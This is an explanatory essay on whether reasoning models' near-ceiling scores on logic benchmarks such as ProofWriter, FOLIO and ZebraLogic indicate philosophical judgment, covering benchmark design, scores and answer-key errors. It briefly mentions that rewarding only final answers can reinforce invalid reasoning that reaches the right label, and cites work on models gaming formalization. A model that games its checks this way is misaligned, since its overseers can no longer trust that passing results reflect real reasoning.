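# What near-ceiling formal logic scores from reasoning models do and do not imply

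## The inference from logic scores to philosophical judgment

Deductive logic is the study of which conclusions must be true if given premises are true. Researchers test language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on it with short puzzles that give some facts and rules, then a statement that may or may not follow from them. The newest models, which reason at length before they answer, now get almost every item right on several of these tests. Since philosophers also rely on argument, one might infer that a model that rarely makes logical errors may be a good guide to philosophical questions too, including questions about what is right or worth wanting. This inference has several steps, and separating them requires a few terms from logic.

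### Valid and sound arguments

An argument, in the logician's sense, is a set of sentences (the premises) together with one more sentence (the conclusion) that is supposed to follow from them. Here is one, lightly reworded from the Open Logic Project's *The scope of logic*, a textbook chapter:

- Every orange is either a fruit or a musical instrument.
- No orange is a fruit.
- So every orange is a musical instrument.

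The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion is true in every case where all its premises are true. A single counterexample, a case with true premises and a false conclusion, makes it invalid. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. The orange argument is valid but unsound because its second premise is false.

*Deduction* is drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Much sensible reasoning is not deductive. For example, it is reasonable to infer that it will snow in Calgary next winter because it has snowed there every winter so far, but the inference is deductively invalid because a winter without snow remains possible.

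A set of sentences is *consistent* if all of them could be true together. An argument is valid exactly when its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion. Someone who accepts that the orange argument is valid but denies that oranges are musical instruments must therefore give up a premise, and logic alone does not settle which one. A critic can attack an argument by showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow. The Open Logic Project remarks that logic helps only with the second kind of attack.

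Most logicians hold that validity depends on an argument's form and never on its subject, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* lays out. English hides form rather well. If Tony is a ferocious tiger then Tony is a tiger, but if Clinton is a lame duck it does not follow that Clinton is a duck. Logicians get round this with artificial languages whose grammar displays the form. The standard one is first-order logic, which has symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some" and applies them to objects and their properties. Translating ordinary sentences into such a language is *formalization*. With O for "is an orange", F for "is a fruit" and M for "is a musical instrument", the orange argument becomes:

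∀x (Ox → (Fx ∨ Mx)), ∀x (Ox → ¬Fx), therefore ∀x (Ox → Mx)

A computer can check that step without any information about oranges.

### How reasoning models learn from checked answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to reason at length, usually in writing, before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on such training, explains that the method is appealing because many tasks have answers that a program can check, even though nobody can easily demonstrate how to reach them.

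*ReSyn* (2026) describes a training loop in which each question comes with a verifier V, a program that marks answers. The model produces several candidate answers a₁, …, a_G, and the verifier gives each a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. An update to the model's parameters then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the loop repeats with another question. A common variant, group relative policy optimization, scores each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the question provides no training signal.

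Logic suits this method unusually well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal logic, with proof checking as the test, as a suitable domain alongside mathematics and computer code. Software can also write the problems, as it did for two of the four tests in *Prove What You Can* (2026), a study of logical inference from English sentences.

A machine can check the steps of a proof as well as the final answer. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model argue for a statement, argue against it, and argue that the premises leave it undecided, then pick one of the three. The arguments for and against include formal proofs, which go to Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *VeriLogic* checks the proofs because rewarding only the final answer can also reward invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right label.

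According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method can use an imperfect check, but the check must be reliable enough that a model that gets better at passing it also gets better at the real task. Nobody has such a check for the question of whether it is wrong to eat meat.

### Open philosophical questions

That question is of a type that *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls conceptual. Such questions have no correct answer that anyone can realistically obtain and no widely accepted method for reaching one, yet people can make progress on them by debating arguments. Ethics, free will and consciousness are the standard examples. An *open philosophical question* is a philosophical question of this type, and some arguments about it are still better than others. A question can be hard without being conceptual. Whether a chemical causes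 cancer may be very hard to find out, but people know what finding out would involve. Many subjects include both types of question. In voting theory, a proof can settle whether a list of axioms contradicts itself, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is an open question.

*Philosophical judgment* is skill at weighing premises, objections and intuitions on open philosophical questions. Cooper and colleagues defend the idea that there is such a skill, even though nobody can check the answers, on the grounds that arguments are easier to assess than conclusions. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should bring about the greatest total good, and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice has said nothing about infinity but nearly irrelevant if she has explicitly limited the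 theory to finite cases, and one can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

Part of the skill is moving between principles and cases. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how a philosopher proposes an analysis, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and tests it against unusual cases. When the analysis conflicts with intuition, the philosopher may revise the analysis or discard the intuition. The goal is reflective equilibrium, in which principles and intuitions fit together as well as they can, though two careful people may reach different equilibria.

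This raises a doubt about what judging "well" could mean. Carlsmith leaves open whether there is an objectively right way to do philosophy, especially ethics. If there isn't, a model judges well when it reasons in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. This matters for inferences from logic scores because training on other subjects might plausibly produce a single correct method but seems less likely to produce one peculiar to humans.

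### Why people want a test of philosophical judgment

Whether logic scores indicate philosophical judgment matters because people already bring moral dilemmas to language models, and matters more because of plans for much more capable systems. On one proposal, developers would build an AI that follows human intent rather than one with the correct values built in, and people would settle questions of value over time with its help. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, counts it as an advantage that nobody has to solve ethics before switching such a system on. People can pursue the obvious near-term improvements and leave the hard questions to a "long reflection". A later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, focuses on the difficulties but still leans towards this plan for the first such systems. Carlsmith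 similarly wants AIs that follow instructions and strengthen the human institutions that will deal with philosophy later.

An AI that follows intent may still be a poor philosopher. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and says that such an AI can make moral errors. The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. People who plan to think through questions of value with such a helper therefore need a way to tell whether it reasons well about them. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, an online essay, points out that a superintelligent helper could work on its own philosophical skill. Even if it could, its users would still need a way to tell whether it had succeeded.

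An AI sometimes has to rely on its own judgment even when it can ask its users. Carlsmith considers an AI that can predict how people will respond to whatever it tells them, and that wants to avoid manipulating them. It could ask them which ways of presenting a matter are fair. But if different wordings of that question would produce opposite answers, the AI must first decide for itself which wording is fair.

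The rival plan depends even more on that judgment. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect on moral arguments.

Logic tests are attractive because they have answer keys, which questions about utilitarianism lack. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* that researchers evaluate models' reasoning almost exclusively where answers can be checked objectively, so it is unclear how models handle value-laden problems. There is some reason to expect them to handle these problems differently. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) note in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, which presents tests of such reasoning, that current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback,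 and that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. If logic scores predicted philosophical judgment, researchers could use them in place of a test that is very difficult to grade.

### The argument in numbered form

The inference from logic scores to philosophical judgment resembles a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, which Bentham's Bulldog reports in *Can AI do philosophy?*. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different habits of reasoning, some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. They would find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust that AI's answers in philosophy. The inference from logic scores relies on much narrower evidence and concerns models that already exist.

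1. Reasoning models score near the ceiling on tests of deductive logic.
2. A score near the ceiling on such tests shows mastery of deduction.
3. A reasoner that has this mastery can apply it to philosophical arguments in ordinary language.
4. A reasoner that can do so judges open philosophical questions well, because either
   - (4a) such judgment consists largely of deduction, or
   - (4b) deductive skill and philosophical judgment both come from one general ability.
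5. So reasoning models judge open philosophical questions well.

The argument is valid, so anyone who denies line 5 must reject at least one of the four premises. Rejecting a premise does not show that line 5 is false, because models might be good at philosophy for reasons unrelated to their logic scores. Line 5 also concerns only ability. Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do philosophy in ways humans would endorse from the disposition to do it that way, and considers disposition the bigger worry.

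Premise 1 is a claim about tests and results. The ceiling is the highest score a perfect reasoner could get, which is below 100% if the answer key contains errors. Models have little room left to improve on at least one test. *Prove What You Can* describes PrOntoQA as nearly solved and uses it only to check that a new method does no harm. The next part examines Premise 1 by looking at what the logic benchmarks test and how high models score.

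Premise 2 infers deductive skill from the score. This inference needs its own defence, because a wrong proof can end in a right answer and a set of puzzles may sample only a small part of deduction. The section on what a near-ceiling score shows about deductive ability tests this inference.

Premise 3 matters here because philosophers mostly write in ordinary prose and leave some of their premises unstated. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) explains that when a model turns English into a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that those premises mean what the English sentences meant. The part on putting ordinary language into logical form discusses this problem.

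Premise 4 has two supports, and either would be enough, so a critic has to answer both. The first, 4a, is a claim about what philosophy consists of. Carlsmith partly supports it by suggesting that a lot of philosophy is plausibly clear conceptual reasoning plus formal logical constraints and a few habits, such as a preference for simple theories. But the same essay lists forecasters' calibration, creativity and sensitivity to language among the abilities philosophy draws on. Claim 4a is tested in the part on why a valid argument can leave a philosophical question open.

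Under 4b, a high logic score would be a sign of a broader ability, so the score could be relevant even if philosophy involves little deduction. Bentham's Bulldog argues along these lines that natural selection never rewarded true beliefs about philosophical puzzles, yet produced a general faculty of reason that has led people to some. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that this could go either way with AI, because careful reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, which would leave a reasoner with bad starting points consistently wrong. The part on arguments that philosophical judgment follows from deductive skill weighs the case for both supports, and the part after it covers experiments on *transfer*, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. If 4b is right, we would expect practice in logic to improve other reasoning too, at least where the practice strengthens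 the general ability and not just skill at logic puzzles.

Line 5 can also be tested directly, without relying on logic scores, by having models rate philosophical arguments and comparing their ratings with those of human experts. The part on how well models judge philosophical arguments reports the results of such tests.

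## What the logic benchmarks ask and how high models score

Premise 1 of the argument is that reasoning models score near the ceiling on tests of deductive logic. Researchers test deduction with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Six come up often: RuleTaker, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA, FOLIO, ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves. In all six, each question contains the information needed to answer it, and a program can work out or check the answer. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty and in how often a guess would be right, and premise 1 is true of only some of them.

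### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

RuleTaker and ProofWriter both come from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, wanted to know whether a language model could learn to apply rules written in English without translating them into a formal language first. They needed a great many questions, so they had a program write them. The program makes up between 1 and 16 facts and between 1 and 9 rules, then applies the rules until nothing new follows. It uses some of the statements that follow as questions, along with some that don't, and turns everything into simple English with templates. Here is an item in that style:

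- Facts: Nora is cold. Nora is green. Pete is blue.
- Rules: Cold people are quiet. If someone is quiet and green then they are smart. Smart people are not rough.

In one example, the model must decide whether the statement "Nora is smart" is true or false. Nora is cold, so she is quiet, and because she is both quiet and green, she is smart. The statement is therefore true, and the question has depth 2 because the proof takes two rule applications. "Nora is rough" is false at depth 3, because one more rule shows that she is not rough. The program that generates the questions controls their depth, so researchers can see whether accuracy falls as proofs get longer.

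Nothing in the item proves or disproves that Pete is smart. The correct answer in RuleTaker is "false", because the benchmark uses the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that can't be proved from the facts and rules as false. People read a railway timetable the same way when they conclude that there is no 3:10 train because none is listed. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added an open-world version, in which the answer is "unknown". This is closer to ordinary argument, where failing to prove a claim does not refute it. Random guessing gets half of RuleTaker's questions right and a third of the open-world ones.

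Even the open-world answers can differ from those of first-order logic. ProofWriter counts a statement as proved only if it is a given fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold, so its rules cannot be applied in reverse. Suppose we add the fact that Pete is rough. Since smart people are not rough, it follows in first-order logic that Pete is not smart, but ProofWriter's answer to "Pete is smart" is still "unknown".

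Models scored near 100% on both tests as soon as the tests appeared. Clark and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on their questions, and it answered 99.2% of new ones correctly at depths up to 5. Tafjord and colleagues did the same with a larger model, T5-11B. It answered 99.7% of the open-world questions correctly and produced an exactly correct proof 98.0% of the time. Near-perfect scores on this type of test therefore predate reasoning models by about four years, and they came from models trained on tens of thousands of questions of exactly the same type.

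Training on short proofs did not always carry over to longer ones. A RoBERTa model trained only on questions of depth 0 and 1 got 12% right at depth 5, far below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because it treated any statement it could not prove as false. Training up to depth 3 raised this to 97.6%. T5-11B, also trained up to depth 3, answered 93.7% of the open-world questions correctly at depth 5 but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%.

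### PrOntoQA

A model that has read a lot about animals can say that a cat is a vertebrate without deducing anything. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, wanted to rule this out, so the two New York University researchers built PrOntoQA around invented categories, such as "wumpus". A program generates a chain of categories, each contained in the next, gives some of them properties, and writes the result out in English. An item looks like this:

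- Every dorvick is a plim. Plims are sour. Every plim is a tazzle. Tazzles are not bright. Each tazzle is a gomber. Ilse is a dorvick.
- True or false: Ilse is bright.

Ilse is a dorvick, so she is a plim, so she is a tazzle, so she is not bright, and the answer is "false". Every step uses the same rule, modus ponens (all Fs are G, this is an F, so this is a G). The only difficulty is choosing which conclusion to draw at each step. For example, "Ilse is a plim" also implies that she is sour, which is true but doesn't help answer the question.

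The program builds the proof before it writes the question, so the correct answer is known in advance. Each question is about either the conclusion or its opposite, with equal probability, so guessing gets 50%. Saparov and He also added distracting sentences to keep models from finding the answer by a shortcut. They varied the number of steps (one, three or five) and whether the sentences followed the order of the proof or reversed it.

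The tests covered OpenAI's 2022 models, each of which was given eight worked examples before every question. Only the largest, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It did quite well on questions that took one or three steps, but its accuracy fell to about 50% on five-step questions with the sentences in reverse order. In the five-step tests with invented categories, 93% of its steps were valid. It usually went wrong by taking a valid step that led away from the goal and then failing to get back. It did much better with real categories and true statements, and going from three steps to five did not lower its accuracy, because it could skip steps using what it already knew. This is good evidence that the test needed invented words.

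### FOLIO

Both of those designs produce stilted English and use few forms of inference. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) was written by people who knew first-order logic, most of them at Yale. It contains 1,430 conclusions for 487 sets of premises and took 980 hours of labour. Its vocabulary is 4,351 words, compared with 101 for RuleTaker.

The writers worked in two ways. For 304 of the sets they opened random Wikipedia pages and made up a story on a topic they found there. For the other 183, a program first chained together valid syllogisms (arguments with two premises about categories, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"), and the writers replaced the letters with realistic content. The chained stories need longer proofs. An item in FOLIO's style might be:

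1. Every bridge in Velden is stone or steel.
2. No stone bridge in Velden carries trams.
3. Every bridge in Velden on the number 4 route carries trams.
4. The Kestrel Bridge is a bridge in Velden on the number 4 route.

"The Kestrel Bridge is steel" is true. The bridge is on the number 4 route, so it carries trams, which means it can't be stone and must be steel. "The Kestrel Bridge is stone" is false for the same reason. "Every steel bridge in Velden carries trams" is unknown because the premises only rule out trams on stone bridges, though a careless reader might answer "true".

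The writers put a formula beside each English sentence. The first premise would become ∀x (Bridge(x) → (Stone(x) ∨ Steel(x))), with "bridge" short for "bridge in Velden". A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then confirmed that the formulas gave the label the writer had chosen. When a proof needed common knowledge that the writer had left out, such as the fact that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, reviewers added it as a premise. The prover can check only the formulas, so human reviewers have to check that each formula matches its sentence.

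Random guessing gets 33.3%, and always answering "true" gets 38.5% on the test questions. With eight worked examples, text-davinci-002 got 49.5%. GPT-4, added in a revision of the paper, got 64.2%, or about 70% with the best general prompting method. GPT-4 did better on the Wikipedia stories (75.4%) than on the chained ones (53.1%). Among the people Han and colleagues tested, computer science students who knew first-order logic got 96.0%, while high school and community college students got 61.8%.

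### ZebraLogic

ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, which Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, built to find out how the performance of language models changes as puzzles grow. Each puzzle has between two and six houses in a row. The houses differ in between two and six respects, such as the name of the occupant and what they drink, and the solver has to work out which value belongs to which house. Here is a small one, with three houses and two attributes:

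- The occupants are Ines, Karl and Omar. One has a cat, one a dog and one a fish.
- The dog's owner lives directly to the left of Omar.
- Ines has the fish.
- Karl is not in the first house.

Ines has the fish, and Omar cannot own the dog because its owner lives next door to him. So Karl has the dog and Omar has the cat. Karl is therefore directly to the left of Omar, so they are in houses 1 and 2 or houses 2 and 3. Karl is not in the first house, so he is in house 2, Omar is in house 3, and Ines is in house 1.

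A program creates each puzzle from its solution. It fills in a grid at random and lists every clue that is true of it. Then it removes clues one at a time, using a solver to check that the rest still allow only one solution, until it cannot remove any more. The puzzles have about ten clues on average.

With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M ways to fill in the grid, where N! is the number of ways to put N things in order. The small puzzle above has (3!)² = 36. The largest in the benchmark, six by six, have 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷. A model gets credit only if the whole grid is right, so guessing is nearly hopeless. Someone who filled in every grid at random, using each value once, would solve about 2% of the puzzles, nearly all of them puzzles with two houses. Checking a finished grid is easy, but nobody knows a method that solves every large puzzle of this type quickly. (The general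 problem is NP-complete.)

Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply as the puzzles got larger, which they called the "curse of complexity". The scores below, in percent, are from their paper. The column headings give the number of ways to fill in the grid.

| Model | Under a thousand | A thousand to a million | A million to ten billion | Over ten billion | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
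| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.6 |

The top two models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are reasoning models, and the others are not. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept its best result, so its lead over R1 may be partly luck. The gap between the reasoning models and the rest is far too large to explain that way.

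Extra reasoning helped more than extra size or extra attempts. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, made 128 attempts at each puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was correct. It solved 69.1% of all the puzzles but only 7.0% of the largest. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about ten times as much as GPT-4o for each puzzle. Its reasoning got longer as the puzzles got harder, but only up to a certain difficulty. Lin and colleagues thought the fall in accuracy suggested that language models' reasoning has inherent limits.

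Later results make that suggestion look too pessimistic, at least for puzzles of these sizes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) lists 87.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reports that Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B scored 80.3% with extended reasoning and 37.7% without it. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (September 2025) gives 89.3% for LongCat-Flash, which it compares with other companies' models in their non-thinking modes. A model can still write out its working in such a mode, and ZebraLogic's standard prompt includes an instruction to do so.

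### Knights and Knaves

In the logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, the people on an island are of two kinds: everything a knight says is true, and everything a knave says is false. One has to work out who is which. Xie and colleagues turned it into a benchmark in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). Their program generates puzzles with two to eight people, each of whom makes a statement, and *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) explains that every puzzle has exactly one solution. Here is one with three people:

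- Vera says that Milo is a knave.
- Milo says that Vera is a knight if and only if Ruth is a knight.
- Ruth says that Milo is a knight.

Ruth and Milo must be of the same kind. If Ruth is a knight, her statement is true, so Milo is a knight too. If she is a knave, her statement is false, so Milo is a knave too.

By similar reasoning, either Vera or Milo is a knight, and the other is a knave.

Vera and Ruth are therefore of different kinds. Milo's statement means that they are of the same kind, so it is false and Milo is a knave. This makes Ruth a knave too, and Vera a knight. The solution is consistent, because Vera's statement is true and the other two are false.

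A computer does the same thing with equations. As *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes, each person becomes a variable that is true for a knight and false for a knave, and each statement becomes a constraint. If v, m and r stand for Vera, Milo and Ruth, the puzzle is:

v ↔ ¬m, m ↔ (v ↔ r), r ↔ m

The symbol "↔" means that its two sides are both true or both false. Only one of the eight ways to assign true and false to the three variables satisfies all three constraints. A random guess is therefore right one time in eight with three people, one in four with two, and one in 256 with eight.

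These puzzles are also popular for training models, which a later part discusses. The evidence on premise 1 below comes from the other benchmarks.

### How close the scores are to the ceiling

*Prove What You Can* has the latest results for ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and FOLIO. It tested five models in November 2026 on about 200 questions from each benchmark. Most were small, fast versions, such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the scores probably understate what the strongest models could do. For ZebraLogic, *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports the best score on the official leaderboard in June 2026 and a higher one from a system that includes a solver.

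The table lists these with the scores at launch. "Trained" means researchers trained the model on questions from the same benchmark. The reasoning column gives the effort setting, or the prompt's instructions if the source describes those instead.

| Benchmark | Model | Date of result | Reasoning | Tools | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | RoBERTa, trained | 2020 | Answer only | None | 99.2 | Clark and colleagues |
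| ProofWriter | T5-11B, trained | 2020 | Answer and proof | None | 99.7 | Tafjord and colleagues |
| ProofWriter | GPT-5 Nano | Nov 2026 | Answer only | None | 96.4 | *Prove What You Can* |
| ProofWriter | Mean of five models | Nov 2026 | Short written reasoning | None | 87.0 | *Prove What You Can* |
| ProofWriter | Mean of five models | Nov 2026 | Translation into logic | Prover | 97.2 | *Prove What You Can* |
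| PrOntoQA | text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Written reasoning | None | About 50 on the hardest items | Saparov and He |
| PrOntoQA | Mean of five models | Nov 2026 | Short written reasoning | None | 99.5 | *Prove What You Can* |
| FOLIO | text-davinci-002 | 2022 paper | Eight examples | None | 49.5 | Han and colleagues |
| FOLIO | GPT-4 | Revision of 2022 paper | Eight examples | None | 64.2 | Han and colleagues |
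| FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1 | 2026 | Formal proof, mean of three runs | Lean | 86.6 | Kim and colleagues |
| FOLIO | GPT-5 | 2026 | Formal proof, mean of three runs | Lean | 85.3 | Kim and colleagues |
| FOLIO | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Nov 2026 | Answer only | None | 85.2 | *Prove What You Can* |
| FOLIO | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Nov 2026 | Structured proof | Prover | 89.0 | *Prove What You Can* |
| ZebraLogic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | Written reasoning | None | 36.2 | Lin and colleagues |
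| ZebraLogic | o1 | Feb 2025 | Extended, best of three runs | None | 81.0 | Lin and colleagues |
| ZebraLogic | DeepSeek-R1 | Feb 2025 | Extended | None | 78.7 | Lin and colleagues |
| ZebraLogic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | Extended | None | 87.4 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| ZebraLogic | o3-mini | Listed June 2026 | High effort | None | 91.7 | *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* |
| ZebraLogic | Devstral Small 2 | Nov 2026 | Translation into constraints | Solver | 97.9 | *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* |

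The rows with a prover or solver are weaker evidence for premise 1 than the others. In the ZebraLogic system, for example, the language model translates the clues and a conventional program finds the solution, so the score mostly measures how well the model translates.

Scores on PrOntoQA are near the ceiling. Four of the five models in *Prove What You Can* got every question right even when asked for only the answer. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 76% that way and 98% when it could write out brief reasoning first.

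In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen downloadable models chains of up to 128 steps, much longer than PrOntoQA's, and most of the models made almost no mistakes. The right answer was always "true", which weakens this evidence, because a model that always said "true" would have had a perfect score. When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "indeterminate" as correct, the models not trained for reasoning scored close to zero. The prompt had not told them how to handle contradictions, but the result is consistent with some of them just following the chain to "true".

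Whether ProofWriter scores are near the ceiling depends on the model. GPT-5 Nano got 96.4%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 53.3% when it gave only an answer and 72.9% with short written reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3 scored in the eighties either way. When the same five models translated each problem into first-order logic and left the proof to a prover, all of them scored between 94% and 100%. So they interpreted the sentences well enough, and most of their mistakes without the prover were probably failures to find the proof.

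Older models without reasoning training do much worse on all three tests. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model of this type, scored 67.6% on PrOntoQA, 55.2% on ProofWriter and 66.2% on FOLIO, even when it reasoned step by step. These scores do not count against premise 1, which is about reasoning models, but the same claim about language models in general would be wrong.

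ZebraLogic scores are harder to judge because the highest one in circulation has no clear source. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard lists 97.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B Thinking, another Alibaba model. But in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the reasoning section of that model's comparison table includes two mathematics competitions and a general test called LiveBench, not ZebraLogic. The figure may come from an announcement or from the notes that accompany the model's files, so it is better to treat it as unconfirmed until someone finds the source.

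The best plain score with a clearer origin is therefore o3-mini's 91.7%, which leaves about one puzzle in twelve unsolved. o3-mini still did much better than o1 on the largest puzzles. These make up 200 of the 1,000 puzzles, and o3-mini failed on about 83 puzzles overall. Even if all its failures were in the largest group, it solved at least 58% of that group, compared with 42.5% for o1. o3-mini was also more than sixteen months old when it topped the official leaderboard in June 2026. Companies had probably stopped submitting newer models, some of which would probably do better. I think ZebraLogic scores are probably near the ceiling, but this is unproven.

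FOLIO is the clear exception, as none of the five models scored above 85.2% on it without a prover. *Prove What You Can* proposes having the model write a structured proof, which a prover checks step by step. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the steps that passed. This raised the average from about 81% to 88.4%, with a best score of 89.0%. A good part of the shortfall therefore came from excessive caution. Models derived useful facts but stopped before the conclusion and answered "uncertain". GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are larger than most of the five, scored 85% to 87% when they wrote proofs for the Lean proof checker, counting only the outputs that Lean accepted as well-formed. The part on putting ordinary language into logical form describes that experiment.

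All of these scores are well below the 96% that students with training in logic achieved. *Prove What You Can* includes only 182 FOLIO questions, so a score of 89% has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is not quite enough to close the gap. FOLIO's answer key contains errors, so the highest achievable score is below 100%, and how much of the gap is due to model mistakes depends on how far below.

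## What a near-ceiling score shows about deductive ability

Premise 2 is that a near-ceiling score shows mastery of deduction. Mastery should mean being able to work out what follows from unfamiliar premises on any subject, even through a long argument. RoBERTa's results on RuleTaker give a reason to doubt Premise 2, because training on short proofs did not always carry over to longer ones. A high score is weak evidence of mastery if the model has seen the questions before or can reach the right answers by invalid steps. A mediocre score can also mislead, because some of a model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

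### Answer-key errors in FOLIO

Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems among the 203 FOLIO problems they used. They had asked models to prove each conclusion true and, in separate runs, to prove it false. The two attempts should never both succeed, so when they did, either the translation into logic or the problem itself was at fault. In seven of the eight problems, the premises contradict each other. Four of the seven share a story in which one premise is that James works in the lab and another is that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. In the other three, the premises imply that Hannah needs to earn money, and also that if she needs to earn money, she doesn't need to. The eighth problem has the wrong label. Its premises put Beijing in northern China, so the answer to whether Beijing is in southern China should be "false", but the official answer is "uncertain".

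Contradictory premises ruin a question because, in standard logic, every statement follows from them. Suppose a story's premises include both "James works in the lab" and "James does not work in the lab." From the first, it follows that either James works in the lab or the moon is made of cheese. The second rules out James working in the lab, so the moon is made of cheese. The same steps can prove that the moon is not made of cheese. "True" and "false" are then equally good answers to any question about the story, and even a perfect reasoner can match the official answer only by luck.

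A second count of errors is larger, but most of those errors don't affect a model that reads the English premises. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) excludes 22 of the 204 problems in an earlier version of the same test set. Four had unbalanced parentheses in their formulas, and ten had a different number of formulas from English premises, which causes trouble only for a theorem prover that reads the formulas. The other eight had labels that did not match their formulas. The table shows the ceiling under each count.

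| What a perfect reasoner misses | Right answers | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight problems found by Kim and colleagues | 195 of 203 | 96.1 |
| The mislabelled problem, plus two thirds of the seven contradictory ones (random guesses among three labels) | 197.3 of 203 | 97.2 |
| The eight mismatched labels in *LINC* | 196 of 204 | 96.1 |
| All 22 problems dropped in *LINC* | 182 of 204 | 89.2 |

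The best FOLIO score in *Prove What You Can* is 89.0%, measured on the 182 problems left after the 22 were removed, so comparing it with the last row does not show that models have reached the ceiling. Even if all eight faulty problems from the other count were still among the 182, a perfect reasoner would get 174 right, or 95.6%. The best system got 162, and known errors in the answer key account for at most eight of its 20 misses.

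The true ceiling may be somewhat lower. The method that exposed the eight faults can find a fault only when a model proves both answers, and Kim and colleagues discuss another problem whose official answer depends on an unstated premise. Still, students trained in logic scored 96.0%, about as high as these ceilings allow, so there is no sign that the answer key has many more faults than have been counted.

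Most of the remaining misses come from excessive caution. Across FOLIO, ProofWriter and a harder test called ProverQA, the five models in *Prove What You Can* answered "uncertain" to 27% of the questions whose answer was "true", but "false" to only 0.2%. When models wrongly answered "uncertain" on ProverQA, whose problems take six to nine steps, their steps were mostly valid, but their chains were about half as long as the successful ones. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where its "true" and "false" answers on FOLIO were right 94% of the time. A model that stops too early hasn't mastered deduction, but it is safer to rely on than one that draws invalid conclusions.

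### Saturation and contamination

High scores need to be interpreted as carefully as mediocre ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that people use "saturation" for two different situations. Ceiling saturation occurs when the strongest two or three models score around 95% or higher, and discriminative saturation when most models score above 90%. Only discriminative saturation makes a test useless for comparing models; a school exam can still be good if a few students get full marks.

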